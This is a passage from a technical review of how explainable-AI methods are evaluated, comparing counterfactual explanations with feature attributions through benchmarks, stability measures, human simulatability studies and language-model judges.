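|---|---|---|---|
| (0.888, 1) | 0.112 | 0.112 | 1 |
| (0.894, 0.976) | 0.130 | 0.109 | 2 |
| (0.909, 0.909) | 0.182 | 0.129 | 2 |

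The top row is best on sparsity and on the sum of changes, while the middle row is best on Euclidean distance. But if the two features are always equal in real data, only (0.909, 0.909) is plausible, and it is the farthest away on both distances.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong, such as a photograph with invisible noise added. Browne and Swift (2020) point out in *Semantics and explanation* that finding one is the same optimisation problem as finding a counterfactual.

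The two searches can even give the same answer. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, analyse models whose score f is linear with weights w. With suitable settings, the search by Wachter and colleagues for a target score s makes the change

x′ − x = (s − f(x)) · w / ‖w‖²

and so does DeepFool, a well-known attack on image classifiers. In the two-feature model, s − f(x) is −0.05 and ‖w‖² is 0.2125, so the change is (−0.106, −0.024). The attack therefore finds (0.894, 0.976), which is the closest counterfactual in Euclidean distance.

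Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared the methods on neural networks that predict income or bail decisions, ranking the features by how much each method changed them. The rankings from Wachter and colleagues' search correlated with those from two gradient-based attacks at 0.92 to 0.97. Explanations and attacks also gave similar rankings when both were required to be plausible. Rankings from C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method that uses a generative model to stay close to real data, correlated at 0.98 and 1.00 with those from an attack that uses a generative model in the same way. However, the comparison let every method change every feature, whereas a lender would normally rule out advice to change one's age.

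Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that an adversarial example is a counterfactual under a different name, but they saw two differences. Attacks usually make tiny changes to many features instead of larger changes to a few, and the altered images don't represent possible worlds. Browne and Swift reject both. They cite attacks that change a single pixel, and altered images that still cause misclassification after being printed and photographed. In their view, the difference lies in what the features mean, since a person can learn something from a change in income but not from a change in one pixel.

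Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, replies that attacks exist for meaningful features too. In his example, an applicant gets a loan by reporting two more pets than she has. He argues that an adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. A perfect classifier would therefore have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two can't be the same.

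Freiesleben's argument seems right, but it implies that the standard measures can miss adversarial counterfactuals. A counterfactual in which a loan applicant has two more pets is valid, close, sparse and plausible, so none of these measures would identify it as adversarial. Detecting a misclassification requires the true label, and nobody knows whether a hypothetical applicant would have repaid. A common substitute is the oracle score, which multiplies the probabilities that the explained model and a separately trained model assign to the new class. Like the second network in the tests of visual counterfactuals, this score penalises a counterfactual that correctly reveals a weakness peculiar to the explained model. An auditor would want to know that the number of pets affects the model's decision, even though an applicant shouldn't act on it.

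According to Freiesleben, a less important difference is that an adversarial example only has to be close to the original input, while a counterfactual has to be the closest input with a different classification. A more distant input may include changes that don't affect the decision, such as a change of gender when the model doesn't use gender. Under this definition, a method that moves farther from the original input to reach a plausible point returns a true counterfactual only if its distance function counts implausibility as distance.

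### What the benchmarks found

CARLA compares 11 counterfactual methods on three data sets, with a neural network and a logistic regression for each. Besides distance, yNN and success rate, Pawelczyk and colleagues count how often a method changes features that it should leave alone, such as age, sex and race. They also count redundant changes, meaning those that one can undo individually without losing the new decision. Some of their results for the neural network on the Adult-Income data are:

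| Method | yNN (high is better) | Redundant changes | Forbidden changes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LIME | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 28% |
| DiCE | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 100% |
| Wachter | 0.23 | 4.45 | 0.83 | 50% |
| FACE (nearest-neighbour version) | 0.60 | 5.11 | 1.41 | 100% |
| CLUE | 0.82 | 8.05 | 1.28 | 100% |
| REVISE | 0.20 | 8.65 | 1.33 | 100% |

FACE returns real data points, and CLUE and REVISE search with generative models. These three methods made the most redundant changes, but a redundant change can be needed to keep a counterfactual realistic. If the two features of the small model are always equal, (0.88, 0.88) is a plausible counterfactual. The change to x2 counts as redundant because the prediction is still "no" when x2 is restored to 1, even though restoring it makes the point unrealistic.

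Methods designed to produce plausible counterfactuals don't always score well on plausibility either. REVISE had a yNN of only 0.20 here, well below DiCE, which doesn't restrict its search to realistic inputs. On the Give Me Some Credit data, REVISE scored 1.00. But 93% of the people in those data belong to the favourable class, so a point with randomly chosen neighbours would score about 0.93. yNN therefore needs a baseline for each data set, just as flip rates need a comparison with random removal.

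AR-LIME turns an attribution into a counterfactual by treating LIME's coefficients as a linear model and finding the smallest change that flips that model's prediction. Its success rate is low, but some of the failures must come from the search rather than from LIME, because the same search succeeded for only 52% of inputs on the logistic regression, where it used the model's true coefficients.

The newer CEL benchmark covers 14 methods and 18 data sets, and no method was best at everything. Among methods that explain single inputs, CADEX found the closest counterfactuals, DiCE changed the fewest features, and PPCEF and C-CHVAE produced counterfactuals with high likelihoods under the density model. Counterfactuals from DiCE and CADEX had lower likelihoods, which suggests that making them closer or sparser made them less plausible. But PPCEF had an advantage because it searches for likely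 points using the same kind of density model that Furman and colleagues used to score plausibility. Two of the benchmark's four researchers also helped to develop PPCEF.

Other comparisons found similar trade-offs. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) compares eight algorithms on 140 data sets. Methods that changed fewer features also tended to stay closer to the input, but more varied counterfactuals were less plausible. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) introduces a method that produced valid counterfactuals for every input in one data set and had the best plausibility scores, but moved the input more than six times as far as another method, M-CELS. M-CELS had a success rate of only 23%, so its shorter distance may partly reflect which inputs it explained.

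It is also unclear whether readers notice these properties. Liedeker and colleagues asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Across all 85, sparsity, proximity and distance from the training data each had a correlation with the combined rating of less than 0.1 in absolute value. Of the seven measures, only the trust score had a significant correlation, at 0.31. This score compares the counterfactual's distance to its new class with its distance to the nearest other class. Within single data sets, some correlations were much stronger, but their signs differed between data sets. For example, the independence of the changed features correlated negatively with several ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity.

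With 25 or 30 counterfactuals per data set, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. The counterfactuals also all came from one method, which probably limited how much they varied. The results are good evidence against using any of these measures as a substitute for people's ratings, but they don't rule out weaker relationships.

### Complexity of an attribution

The nearest thing to sparsity for an attribution is complexity, which Bhatt and colleagues define as the entropy of the normalised scores:

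complexity = −sum over i of pᵢ · ln(pᵢ), where pᵢ = |φᵢ| / (sum of all |φⱼ|)

Complexity is 0 when one feature has all the importance and ln(n) when n features share it equally. For the attribution (0.45, 0.10), the shares are 0.82 and 0.18, so the complexity is about 0.47.

The same formula also applies to the changes in a counterfactual, but the comparison with the attribution then depends on the distance function that the search used. A counterfactual that changes only x1 scores 0, which would make it simpler than the attribution. The closest point in Euclidean distance, (0.894, 0.976), scores 0.47, the same as the attribution, because it changes each feature in proportion to its weight. The comparison also depends on units, since measuring income in pence instead of pounds would give it a larger share of the total change.

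Sparsity and complexity measure different things, even in suitable units. If a model relies equally on 20 features, a faithful attribution has a complexity of ln(20), or about 3, but changing one feature may still flip a decision. The attribution then scores higher because it correctly describes the model's reliance on all 20 features, whereas the counterfactual only has to include a change that flips the decision. It is fairer to compare sparsity with the switching point, since both count changed features.

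### Stability of both kinds

An explanation is stable if similar inputs get similar explanations. For attributions, one common measure is the local Lipschitz estimate, which Zhu and colleagues calculate as

L(x) = max over x̃ near x of ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖ / ‖x − x̃‖

This is the largest change in the attribution φ per unit of change in the input, so lower is better. A related measure, maximum sensitivity, is the largest change in the attribution within a fixed distance of the input, without dividing by the change in the input.

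Both depend on what the numbers in the attribution represent. In the two-feature model, the gradient is (0.45, 0.10) everywhere, so its L is 0. SHAP values with a baseline of (0, 0) are (0.45·x1, 0.1·x2), which change with the input, so their L is 0.45. Both attributions describe this model perfectly, so the higher L doesn't make SHAP the worse explanation. A method that gave every input the same attribution would also have an L of 0, regardless of the model.

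Counterfactuals can fit the same formula if φ(x) stands for the changed input. A method that gave every refused applicant the same approved profile would be perfectly stable, but most applicants would be far from that profile. The closest counterfactual can change abruptly. If x2 has 4.5 times the spread of x1, the distance from (1, 1) to a "no" is almost the same whether x1 or x2 is changed, and a slight change in the input can switch the advice from one feature to the other.

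Stability in this sense differs from robustness. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025) define robustness as staying valid when the data or the model changes in realistic ways (*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*). Close counterfactuals are fragile because they are right next to the threshold. If retraining raises the weight of x1 from 0.45 to 0.46, the counterfactual (0.88, 1) scores 0.505 and is a "yes" again. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, describes severe robustness problems in leading methods.

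An L for attributions and an L for counterfactuals don't share a scale, since one measures changes in importance and the other measures changes in the recommended input. A tester could compare the sets of features instead, by checking how many of the changed features stay the same for a neighbouring input and doing the same for an equal number of top-ranked features. The main pairs of measures are:

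| For counterfactuals | For attributions | On one scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Switching point | Yes, with the same replacement rule |
| Sparsity | Complexity | No |
| Proximity | Distance moved along the ranking until the decision flips | Yes, with the same distance function |
| Plausibility | None, since an attribution contains no changed input | No |
| L of the changed input | L of the importance scores | No |
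| Overlap of changed features between neighbours | Overlap of top features between neighbours | Yes, with sets of equal size |

### Choosing an explanation by the model's uncertainty

Zhu and colleagues use distance and stability to decide which kind of explanation a person should get. When epistemic uncertainty is high, they recommend giving neither and telling the person that the model lacks training for such cases. Otherwise, they recommend a counterfactual if aleatoric uncertainty is high and SHAP if it is low. They reason that high aleatoric uncertainty usually comes from overlapping classes. In those regions, an example of another class is close by, but a small change in the input can alter the prediction and therefore the SHAP values. SHAP should be more stable where the classes are well separated.

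To test this, they used ten tabular data sets with between 150 and 596 examples. The model gives each input the most common label among its seven nearest training points. For every test input, they measured the distance to its counterfactual and the L of its SHAP values, and correlated each with aleatoric uncertainty. They repeated the counterfactual part on 100 random splits of the data and the SHAP part on only five, because SHAP takes much longer to compute.

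They estimated aleatoric uncertainty in three ways: from the labels of the seven nearest training points ("neighbours" in the table), from the distances to the centre of each class ("centres"), and from the average entropy of the trees in a random forest ("forest"). If they are right, the correlations with distance should be negative and those with L positive. Correlations with the wrong sign are in bold. In the SHAP columns, the first number covers all test inputs and the second leaves out the 30% with the highest epistemic uncertainty.

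| Data set | Distance, neighbours | Distance, centres | Distance, forest | L of SHAP, neighbours | L of SHAP, centres | L of SHAP, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | −0.83 | −0.52 | −0.29 | 0.13 / 0.43 | 0.28 / 0.37 | 0.36 / 0.07 |
| Ecoli | −0.53 | −0.21 | −0.13 | 0.56 / 0.57 | 0.08 / 0.12 | 0.37 / 0.39 |
| Glass | −0.55 | −0.27 | **0.15** | 0.36 / 0.53 | 0.19 / 0.33 | 0.14 / 0.11 |
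| Heart | −0.79 | −0.33 | −0.13 | 0.21 / 0.48 | 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.37 / 0.44 |
| Ionosphere | −0.61 | −0.04 | **0.30** | **−0.30** / 0.18 | 0.05 / 0.11 | 0.15 / 0.30 |
| Iris | −0.58 | −0.73 | −0.50 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.33 / 0.26 | 0.56 / 0.17 |
| Liver | −0.82 | −0.38 | −0.11 | 0.41 / 0.50 | 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.23 / 0.32 |
| Parkinson | −0.89 | −0.66 | −0.69 | 0.46 / 0.46 | 0.26 / 0.06 | 0.41 / 0.32 |
| Sonar | −0.82 | −0.32 | −0.07 | **−0.15** / **−0.05** | 0.05 / 0.19 | 0.22 / 0.17 |
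| Wine | −0.45 | −0.49 | −0.29 | **−0.31** / 0.52 | 0.38 / 0.38 | 0.39 / 0.39 |

The correlations had the predicted sign in 28 of 30 cases for distance and in 27 of 30 for SHAP on all test inputs. Leaving out the inputs with high epistemic uncertainty raised 19 of the SHAP correlations and lowered seven. A fourth estimate, which works only with two classes, had a correlation of 0.16 for distance on the ionosphere data, the opposite sign to the one predicted.

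The strongest correlations result partly from how the measures are defined. The classifier and the "neighbours" estimate both use the seven nearest training points, and the counterfactual is the nearest training point with a label other than the predicted one. If one of the seven has such a label, the estimated uncertainty rises and the counterfactual is guaranteed to be close. The correlation between estimated uncertainty and distance to the counterfactual averages −0.69 for the neighbours estimate, but only −0.40 for the centres estimate and −0.18 for the forest estimate, both of which depend less on those seven points.

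The tiny p-values add little information. For the wine data, Zhu and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻²⁷⁵ from a data set of 178 examples. That is possible only by pooling the 100 splits, which test the same examples repeatedly. The p-values also don't distinguish right from wrong signs, and even the correlation of 0.30 for ionosphere is highly significant.

A bigger problem is that the recommendation does not follow from these correlations. The study measures distance for counterfactuals and stability for SHAP, so it never compares the two on one scale. Even if counterfactuals get closer and SHAP gets less stable as aleatoric uncertainty rises, SHAP could still be the more stable of the two at every level of uncertainty. Choosing between them would require measuring the same property for both on the same inputs.

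A counterfactual can be close to its input without being stable, although Zhu and colleagues treat short distances as evidence of robustness. Suppose a model has one feature, the classes overlap, and the model predicts "yes" at 0.50 and 0.51. The nearest training points labelled "no" are at 0.48 and 0.53. An input of 0.50 gets the counterfactual 0.48, and an input of 0.51 gets 0.53. A change of 0.01 in the input has moved the counterfactual by 0.05 and reversed the advice from "lower" to "raise", so L is at least 5. If the classes are well separated and the nearest "no" is at 0.30, inputs of 0.90 and 0.91 both get 0.30, so the counterfactual doesn't move even though it is about 30 times as far away.

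Sokol and colleagues want a counterfactual to be discriminative, meaning clearly distinguishable from similar inputs outside the new class. They give a point in a region of overlap as an example of one that isn't. By this standard, the nearest training point is a poor choice in the overlapping regions where Zhu and colleagues recommend it.

The counterfactual may not be valid. The definition requires the training point's recorded label to differ from the model's prediction for the input, but it doesn't require the model to give that point a different class. Suppose a training point labelled "no" has six "yes" points as its closest neighbours. A model that uses the seven nearest training points would count the point itself and those six, and so predict "yes" by six votes to one. An approved applicant moved to that point would still be approved. Such points are most common where classes overlap,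 so the share of invalid counterfactuals could rise with aleatoric uncertainty even as the distances shrink. Running the model on each counterfactual would show how often this happens.

The evidence for withholding explanations is weaker. For the glass data, Zhu and colleagues show the SHAP explanation of the test input with the highest epistemic uncertainty. That input is an outlier on the two features that SHAP ranks highest. For a network trained on only 2,000 images to read handwritten digits, they show a nonsensical counterfactual for the most uncertain image. Both examples are hand-picked extremes, and testing whether rejected explanations are generally worse would require scoring them against the accepted ones.

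## Can people predict the model's behaviour from the explanation?

Simulatability is how well someone who has seen an explanation can predict the model's output on new inputs. Unlike most of the criteria so far, it requires people to read the explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, describe two versions. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output after a stated change to that input.

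The usual score is a gain:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the same difference, with a trained model as the reader. The formula uses only the predictions, so it applies equally to attributions, counterfactuals and paragraphs of text. Readers, rather than the tester, convert an attribution into a changed input or a counterfactual into a ranking, so the gain depends on what they infer as well as on what the explanation contains.

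### How the test inputs can favour one kind

The two-feature model computes the score 0.45·x1 + 0.1·x2 and answers "yes" if it is at least 0.5. Suppose one reader sees the counterfactual (0.88, 1) for the input (1, 1), and another sees a chart with the importances 0.45 and 0.10. If the test input is (0.8, 1), the first reader will probably answer "no", correctly, because x1 is even lower than in the counterfactual. The second can't tell how large a change is needed to flip the answer, but can tell whether halving x1 or halving x2 lowers the score more, which the first would have to guess. Both may well get (1, 0.4) wrong. It scores 0.49, a "no", but the counterfactual gives no information about x2 and the chart makes x2 look unimportant.

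How well people can predict the model's behaviour also depends on how the explanation is presented. Because this model is linear, a careful reader could work out all three answers if the chart also showed the score, the threshold and the baseline of zero.

Which type of explanation helps most can also depend on whether the model's features act linearly. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, gave 340 participants linear weights, decision-tree rules or both, and collected 27,600 trials. Weights helped most on wine quality, where the features act roughly linearly, and rules helped most on whether mushrooms are edible, where the features don't. The study didn't include counterfactual explanations, but it shows how a comparison on a single data set can mislead.

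### Side-by-side studies with people

Hase and Bansal designed their test to isolate the effect of the explanations. In the forward version, people studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the output for the same new inputs again. The new inputs were never among the explained examples, because a LIME explanation includes a predicted probability, which would reveal the answer. The model was right on half of the inputs, so people couldn't succeed by guessing the true label.

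The participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, and they completed 39 tests. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000. One of the five explanation methods was LIME. Another, "Decision Boundary", was a counterfactual shown as a series of edits, with the model's score margin after each one. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points with 95% margins of error, were:

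| | LIME | Decision Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Income data, both tasks | 11.25 ± 8.83 | 5.27 ± 10.08 |
| Film reviews, both tasks | 0.99 ± 9.58 | −1.93 ± 13.25 |
| Forward simulation, both data sets | 5.70 ± 9.05 | −0.92 ± 11.87 |
| Counterfactual simulation, both data sets | 5.25 ± 10.59 | 2.48 ± 11.62 |

Only LIME's gain on the income data was statistically significant (p = 0.014). This doesn't show that LIME is better than the counterfactual, because the gap between them on that data is about 6 points, with a margin of error of roughly 13 if the two estimates are independent. LIME's gain could also be due to chance, since ten independent comparisons of useless methods would produce at least one p-value that low about 13% of the time.

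Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, ran a much larger experiment. They randomly assigned people to see no explanation, one of two importance-style explanations, similar past cases, or counterfactuals. In one task, 782 participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and in the other, 561 predicted the main tree species in an area of forest. For each of 32 cases, people made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and any explanation, and then made a final prediction. A final survey tested their understanding of the model. The effects differed greatly between the two tasks, and many explanations achieved none of the study's three aims (understanding, awareness of the model's uncertainty and well-calibrated trust) on the task that people knew less about.

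The closest recent comparison is by Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*. They randomly assigned 236 online participants to no explanation, SHAP values, ordinary counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each feature instead of a single value. The model predicted house prices from ten features. Participants went through three blocks:

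- In 20 trials, they saw the model's prediction and the explanation, and estimated the true price.
- In 20 more, they saw only the house and estimated both the true price and the model's prediction. They then saw the correct answers and the explanation.
- In the last 30, they chose whether to rely on the model or on their own estimate. Half of these trials hid three features.

The four groups did not differ significantly in the second block, which measures simulatability. In the first block, errors were smaller than in the control group by 0.164 standard deviations with intervals, 0.123 with ordinary counterfactuals and 0.097 with SHAP (after a transformation of the errors). Only the difference for intervals was significant. Röber and colleagues describe intervals as clearly superior to the other explanations in their abstract, but report in their discussion that the explanation types did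 not differ significantly from one another.

The null result on simulatability is not conclusive either. People were paid £1.50 for a survey and 70 trials that took about 25 minutes, and they may not have studied the explanations closely. Every counterfactual described how the predicted price could fall by €50,000, and none could change the postcode area, energy efficiency or monument status. SHAP could assign importance to all three, so readers of the two kinds of explanation were not learning about the same features.

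Other studies have been more favourable to counterfactuals. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a large experiment on people working with software agents, highlights their benefits. Röber and colleagues cite several others that found counterfactuals improved understanding, and some that found no improvement. In studies with people, neither kind of explanation has been reliably better at helping them predict a model.

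### Predicting, deciding, trusting and liking

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* separates three things a person might understand: the right answer to the task, the model's answer, and where the model goes wrong. Simulatability concerns the model's answer, so someone could predict every output of a model and still accept all its mistakes.

In Röber and colleagues' study, interval counterfactuals improved people's price estimates when they could see the model's prediction, but didn't help them predict the model's output. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) found that seeing a model's prediction tended to make people's decisions more accurate, but found no conclusive evidence that adding an explanation improved accuracy further.

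In the third block, people who had seen interval counterfactuals trusted the model more, choosing it significantly more often than the control group, although they were no better at predicting it. The effect disappeared when some features were hidden. Relying on the model more was probably sensible here, because people tended to make larger errors on their own. But Röber and colleagues didn't vary the model's accuracy, so we can't tell whether people would also have relied more on a bad model.

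People's opinions of an explanation are an even weaker guide to whether it helps them predict the model. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". On the income data, a combination of four methods had the second-highest average rating, 5.10, but raised the accuracy of participants' predictions by 0.33 percentage points. They found no evidence that ratings were related to accuracy, though a small relationship is possible, since a rise in rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and 5.3 percentage points. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) reports that interactive counterfactuals raised trust and perceived understanding compared with static explanations. Both outcomes are self-reported, so they don't measure whether participants understood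 the system better.

### The share of methods tested on people

Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 11% of machine-learning papers included a user study, which is still the most recent figure. Their survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where such studies are more common. For counterfactual methods, Röber and colleagues cite a 2023 figure of 7% with any user evaluation.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, give a much lower figure of 0.7% (128 of 18,254 papers). They counted a paper only if its title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", so they missed studies described in other words, and the figure is better read as a minimum. Of the 128 papers, 13 didn't report how many people took part.

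### Language models as the predictor

Because studies with people are slow and expensive, researchers increasingly ask a language model to read the explanation and make the predictions. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to test systems in which a language model runs explanation tools and writes up the results. Its benchmark uses three trained players of Crafter, a survival game with many possible actions. One player aims to find diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. Each of the 41 scenarios consists of a player, a game state and a question. Ten questions are about why the player acted as it did, 11 about what it would do if something were different, 10 about what would make it act differently, and 10 about its plans.

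To score an answer, an evaluator model reads it and writes five tests. Each test consists of a claim from the explanation, an edit to the game state and the action that the claim implies. The benchmark applies the edit and runs the actual player. Simulation accuracy is the share of predicted actions that the player takes, so the evaluator chooses the tests but doesn't decide whether the predictions were correct.

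| How the explanation was produced | Simulation accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of several tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools, fixed workflow | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, then general reflection on the draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| The same, then testing of the draft's claims (FAX) | 0.46 | 0.97 |

FAX, Kim and colleagues' proposed method, checks doubtful claims by editing the state and running the player, and removes those that fail. Its score of 0.46 means that slightly fewer than half of the predictions about the player's actions were correct, not that 46% of the statements in its explanations were. The comparison favours FAX somewhat, because the scoring repeats the kind of experiment that FAX uses to filter its claims. And since every explanation gets its own tests, the tests may be easier for one that makes a few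 narrow claims. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a fixed set of test states.

The benchmark shows that fluency is a poor indicator of accuracy. It doesn't compare attributions with counterfactuals, because the systems with tools could use both SHAP and a counterfactual search.

A language model can also score well on familiar data without any access to the classifier. On three well-known tabular data sets, where guessing would score 0.5, such a model scored 0.74 and FAX scored 0.70. Kim and colleagues then retrained each classifier without its most important feature. FAX scored 0.71 on the new classifiers, while the language model without access fell to 0.60 or 0.68 (the paper gives both figures). Much of that model's original score probably came from general knowledge of what usually predicts diabetes or a bad loan.

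### Can a language model stand in for a person?

*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) used seven language models in place of people to repeat a human study of counterfactual and causal explanations. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, though some models matched the human participants better than others.

Later results are less encouraging. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people yes-or-no questions with GPT-4's answers, asked them to predict its answers to altered versions, and compared the results with those of language-model judges. On the questions that people had answered, the judge made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time, against roughly 50% by chance. Averaged over several models' explanations, explanations raised the accuracy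 of a weaker judge by about 0.31 and of a stronger one by about 0.15. They raised people's accuracy by 0.02, from 0.614 to 0.634. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, since the judges could decline to guess.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) question whether automated judges can be trusted, because they may solve the task themselves instead of simulating the model. They built on *ConSim*, an earlier protocol, and tested attributions, written rationales and descriptions of concepts that the model uses. The model got half of the test inputs wrong, so a judge that always gave the true label would score 0.5. Judges that saw only the task and the class names, without explanations, scored above 0.7 on several data sets, which means they shared at least 40% of the model's errors. Adding explanations changed the scores little. For a classifier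 of medical professions, judges averaged 0.712 both with a method that described the "dentist" class using dental terms and with one that used words that counted against the class, such as "Scholarship" and "Professor".

Hiding the class names prevents this shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues added a fake explanation that only reveals which hidden label means "surgeon", and it beat every real concept method. They recommend including this kind of control, more inputs that the model gets wrong, and several different judges.

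The choice of judge can even reverse the result. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained language models to explain their own behaviour, then tested the explanations on five judges of different strength. The trained explanations helped the weak judges and misled the strong ones, because the explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking language models against people for every new use. That seems the right standard for comparing kinds of explanation. A language-model judge can screen out explanations that fail badly, but a small difference between two methods could easily disappear or reverse with human readers.

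### Counterfactuals that language models give for their own answers

A language model can also try to predict its own behaviour by generating a changed input that would have led it to a different answer. A tester can check the prediction by giving the model that input in a new conversation.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on predicting income, house prices and heart disease from two to four features. They ran each model on every combination of feature values, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, so they knew the closest real counterfactual x* for each input x. They could then measure how far the model's own counterfactual x′ overshot:

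excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

The distance d runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the distance between opposite extremes of the data. When simply asked for a counterfactual, OpenAI's o3 always gave a valid one, but the average excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When it had to raise a predicted house price above $1,500,000, 46% of its answers were the largest house in the data, with every feature at its maximum. These answers are valid, but a reader learns almost nothing from them about where the decision changes.

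Asking for the smallest possible change caused the opposite failure, with average validity across the models falling from 97% to 36% on the income data. The valid answers were now very close to the best possible (o3's excess distance was 0.01 to 0.02), partly because a tiny edit succeeds mainly when the input is already near the decision boundary. Across all models and data sets, only 14.9% of answers were valid and made the smallest possible change. Unstable predictions don't explain the failures, because when Mayne and colleagues reworded the income task in 50 ways for one model, 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under every wording.

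In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the models' own answers would change. Larger models succeeded more often, and the share of edits that changed the answer was about 12 percentage points higher with each doubling in size. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance, but they tested only larger models and also measured whether edits were larger than necessary. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close the edits were to the original text, which can't show whether a smaller edit would have worked. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, so the exact rates may be out of date.

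One of Kalyvas and colleagues' prompts asked the model to identify the key evidence before editing it. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the words people had marked as important, but they flipped the model's answer less often, so anyone judging them by how sensible they looked would have preferred the worse explanations.

### Persuasive but false explanations

A common objection to human tests is that a convincing explanation can pass them without being true. This objection clearly applies to tests that measure ratings or trust. In Hong and Roth's study, people's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 after they saw explanations, but they made only about 15 more correct predictions in 700. Some people changed a right answer to a wrong one because of a plausible detail.

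Testing how accurately people predict a model's behaviour from its explanation guards against false explanations, because these should lead to false predictions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which introduced counterfactual simulation for language models' explanations, gives an example. GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich might be hard to find in Casablanca because pork is not commonly eaten in Morocco. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that pork belly isn't.

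Whether a prediction test exposes a false explanation depends on the test questions. Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier relied on words like "Posting" but was right on 94% of held-out posts. A false explanation that it recognises religious vocabulary would lead readers to predict the true label. If they always identified that label correctly, they would match the classifier on 94% of held-out posts, but on only 50% of a sample in which half of the classifier's answers were wrong, as in Hase and Bansal's design. The way a question is altered also matters. In Hong and Roth's study, people's accuracy before seeing any explanation ranged from 0.36 to 0.82 depending on the type of alteration, and the gain from explanations ranged from −0.02 to 0.06.

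A simulation test can expose a false explanation if the tester chooses inputs on which the explanation and the model disagree, but this is difficult without already suspecting what is false. A small improvement in people's predictions also doesn't show that an explanation is false, because true explanations can mislead. For example, a lender might refuse only applicants in a middle income band. An applicant near the bottom of the band could correctly be told that they would have been approved with a slightly lower income. Readers may conclude that the lender prefers lower incomes and wrongly predict a refusal for someone far above the band. The counterfactual would do badly in a simulation test even though one run of the model confirms it.

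## Tests with known answers, and tests of the measures themselves

Readers can misunderstand a true explanation, and faithfulness scores depend on which altered inputs the tester chose. Some researchers therefore construct cases where they already know the right explanation and can check explanations against it. Others test the measures themselves to find out how far to trust the scores.

### Building an answer key

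The simplest approach is to generate the data from a formula. A tester might let only three of ten features determine the label, train a model on the data, and check whether explanations identify those three. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues count OpenXAI among the benchmarks that use such synthetic data, and they see two problems with the approach. The formula sets how much each feature matters overall, while an attribution describes a single input. The trained model may also have learned something other than the formula.

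If the tester writes the model by hand, for example as a list of if-then rules, the relevant features can be read directly from the rules, which avoids any mismatch between the formula and the model. But a list of rules can't be used to test attribution methods that work backwards through the layers of a trained network, because it has no layers.

Testers can also plant a signal in otherwise realistic inputs. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, mention brain scans with artificial lesions and images in which the colour of one part of an object reveals the class. Another example is a planted shortcut, such as a watermark on every picture of a horse. The model may not use the planted signal, so the tester has to remove it and see whether the predictions change.

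### Taking the key from the trained model

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' own framework takes the answer key from the model's behaviour. It builds on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds that each consist of a beak, eyes, feet, tail, wings and body. The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate the birds, some with parts missing, and train a classifier on them.
2. Remove one part from a test image and fill the gap with the background behind it.
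3. Record how far the classifier's score falls. This is the true importance of that part.
4. Repeat for the other parts and compare the results with the attribution.

The classifier has seen incomplete birds in training, so the altered images are familiar to it. This avoids the main problem with removing features from real photographs.

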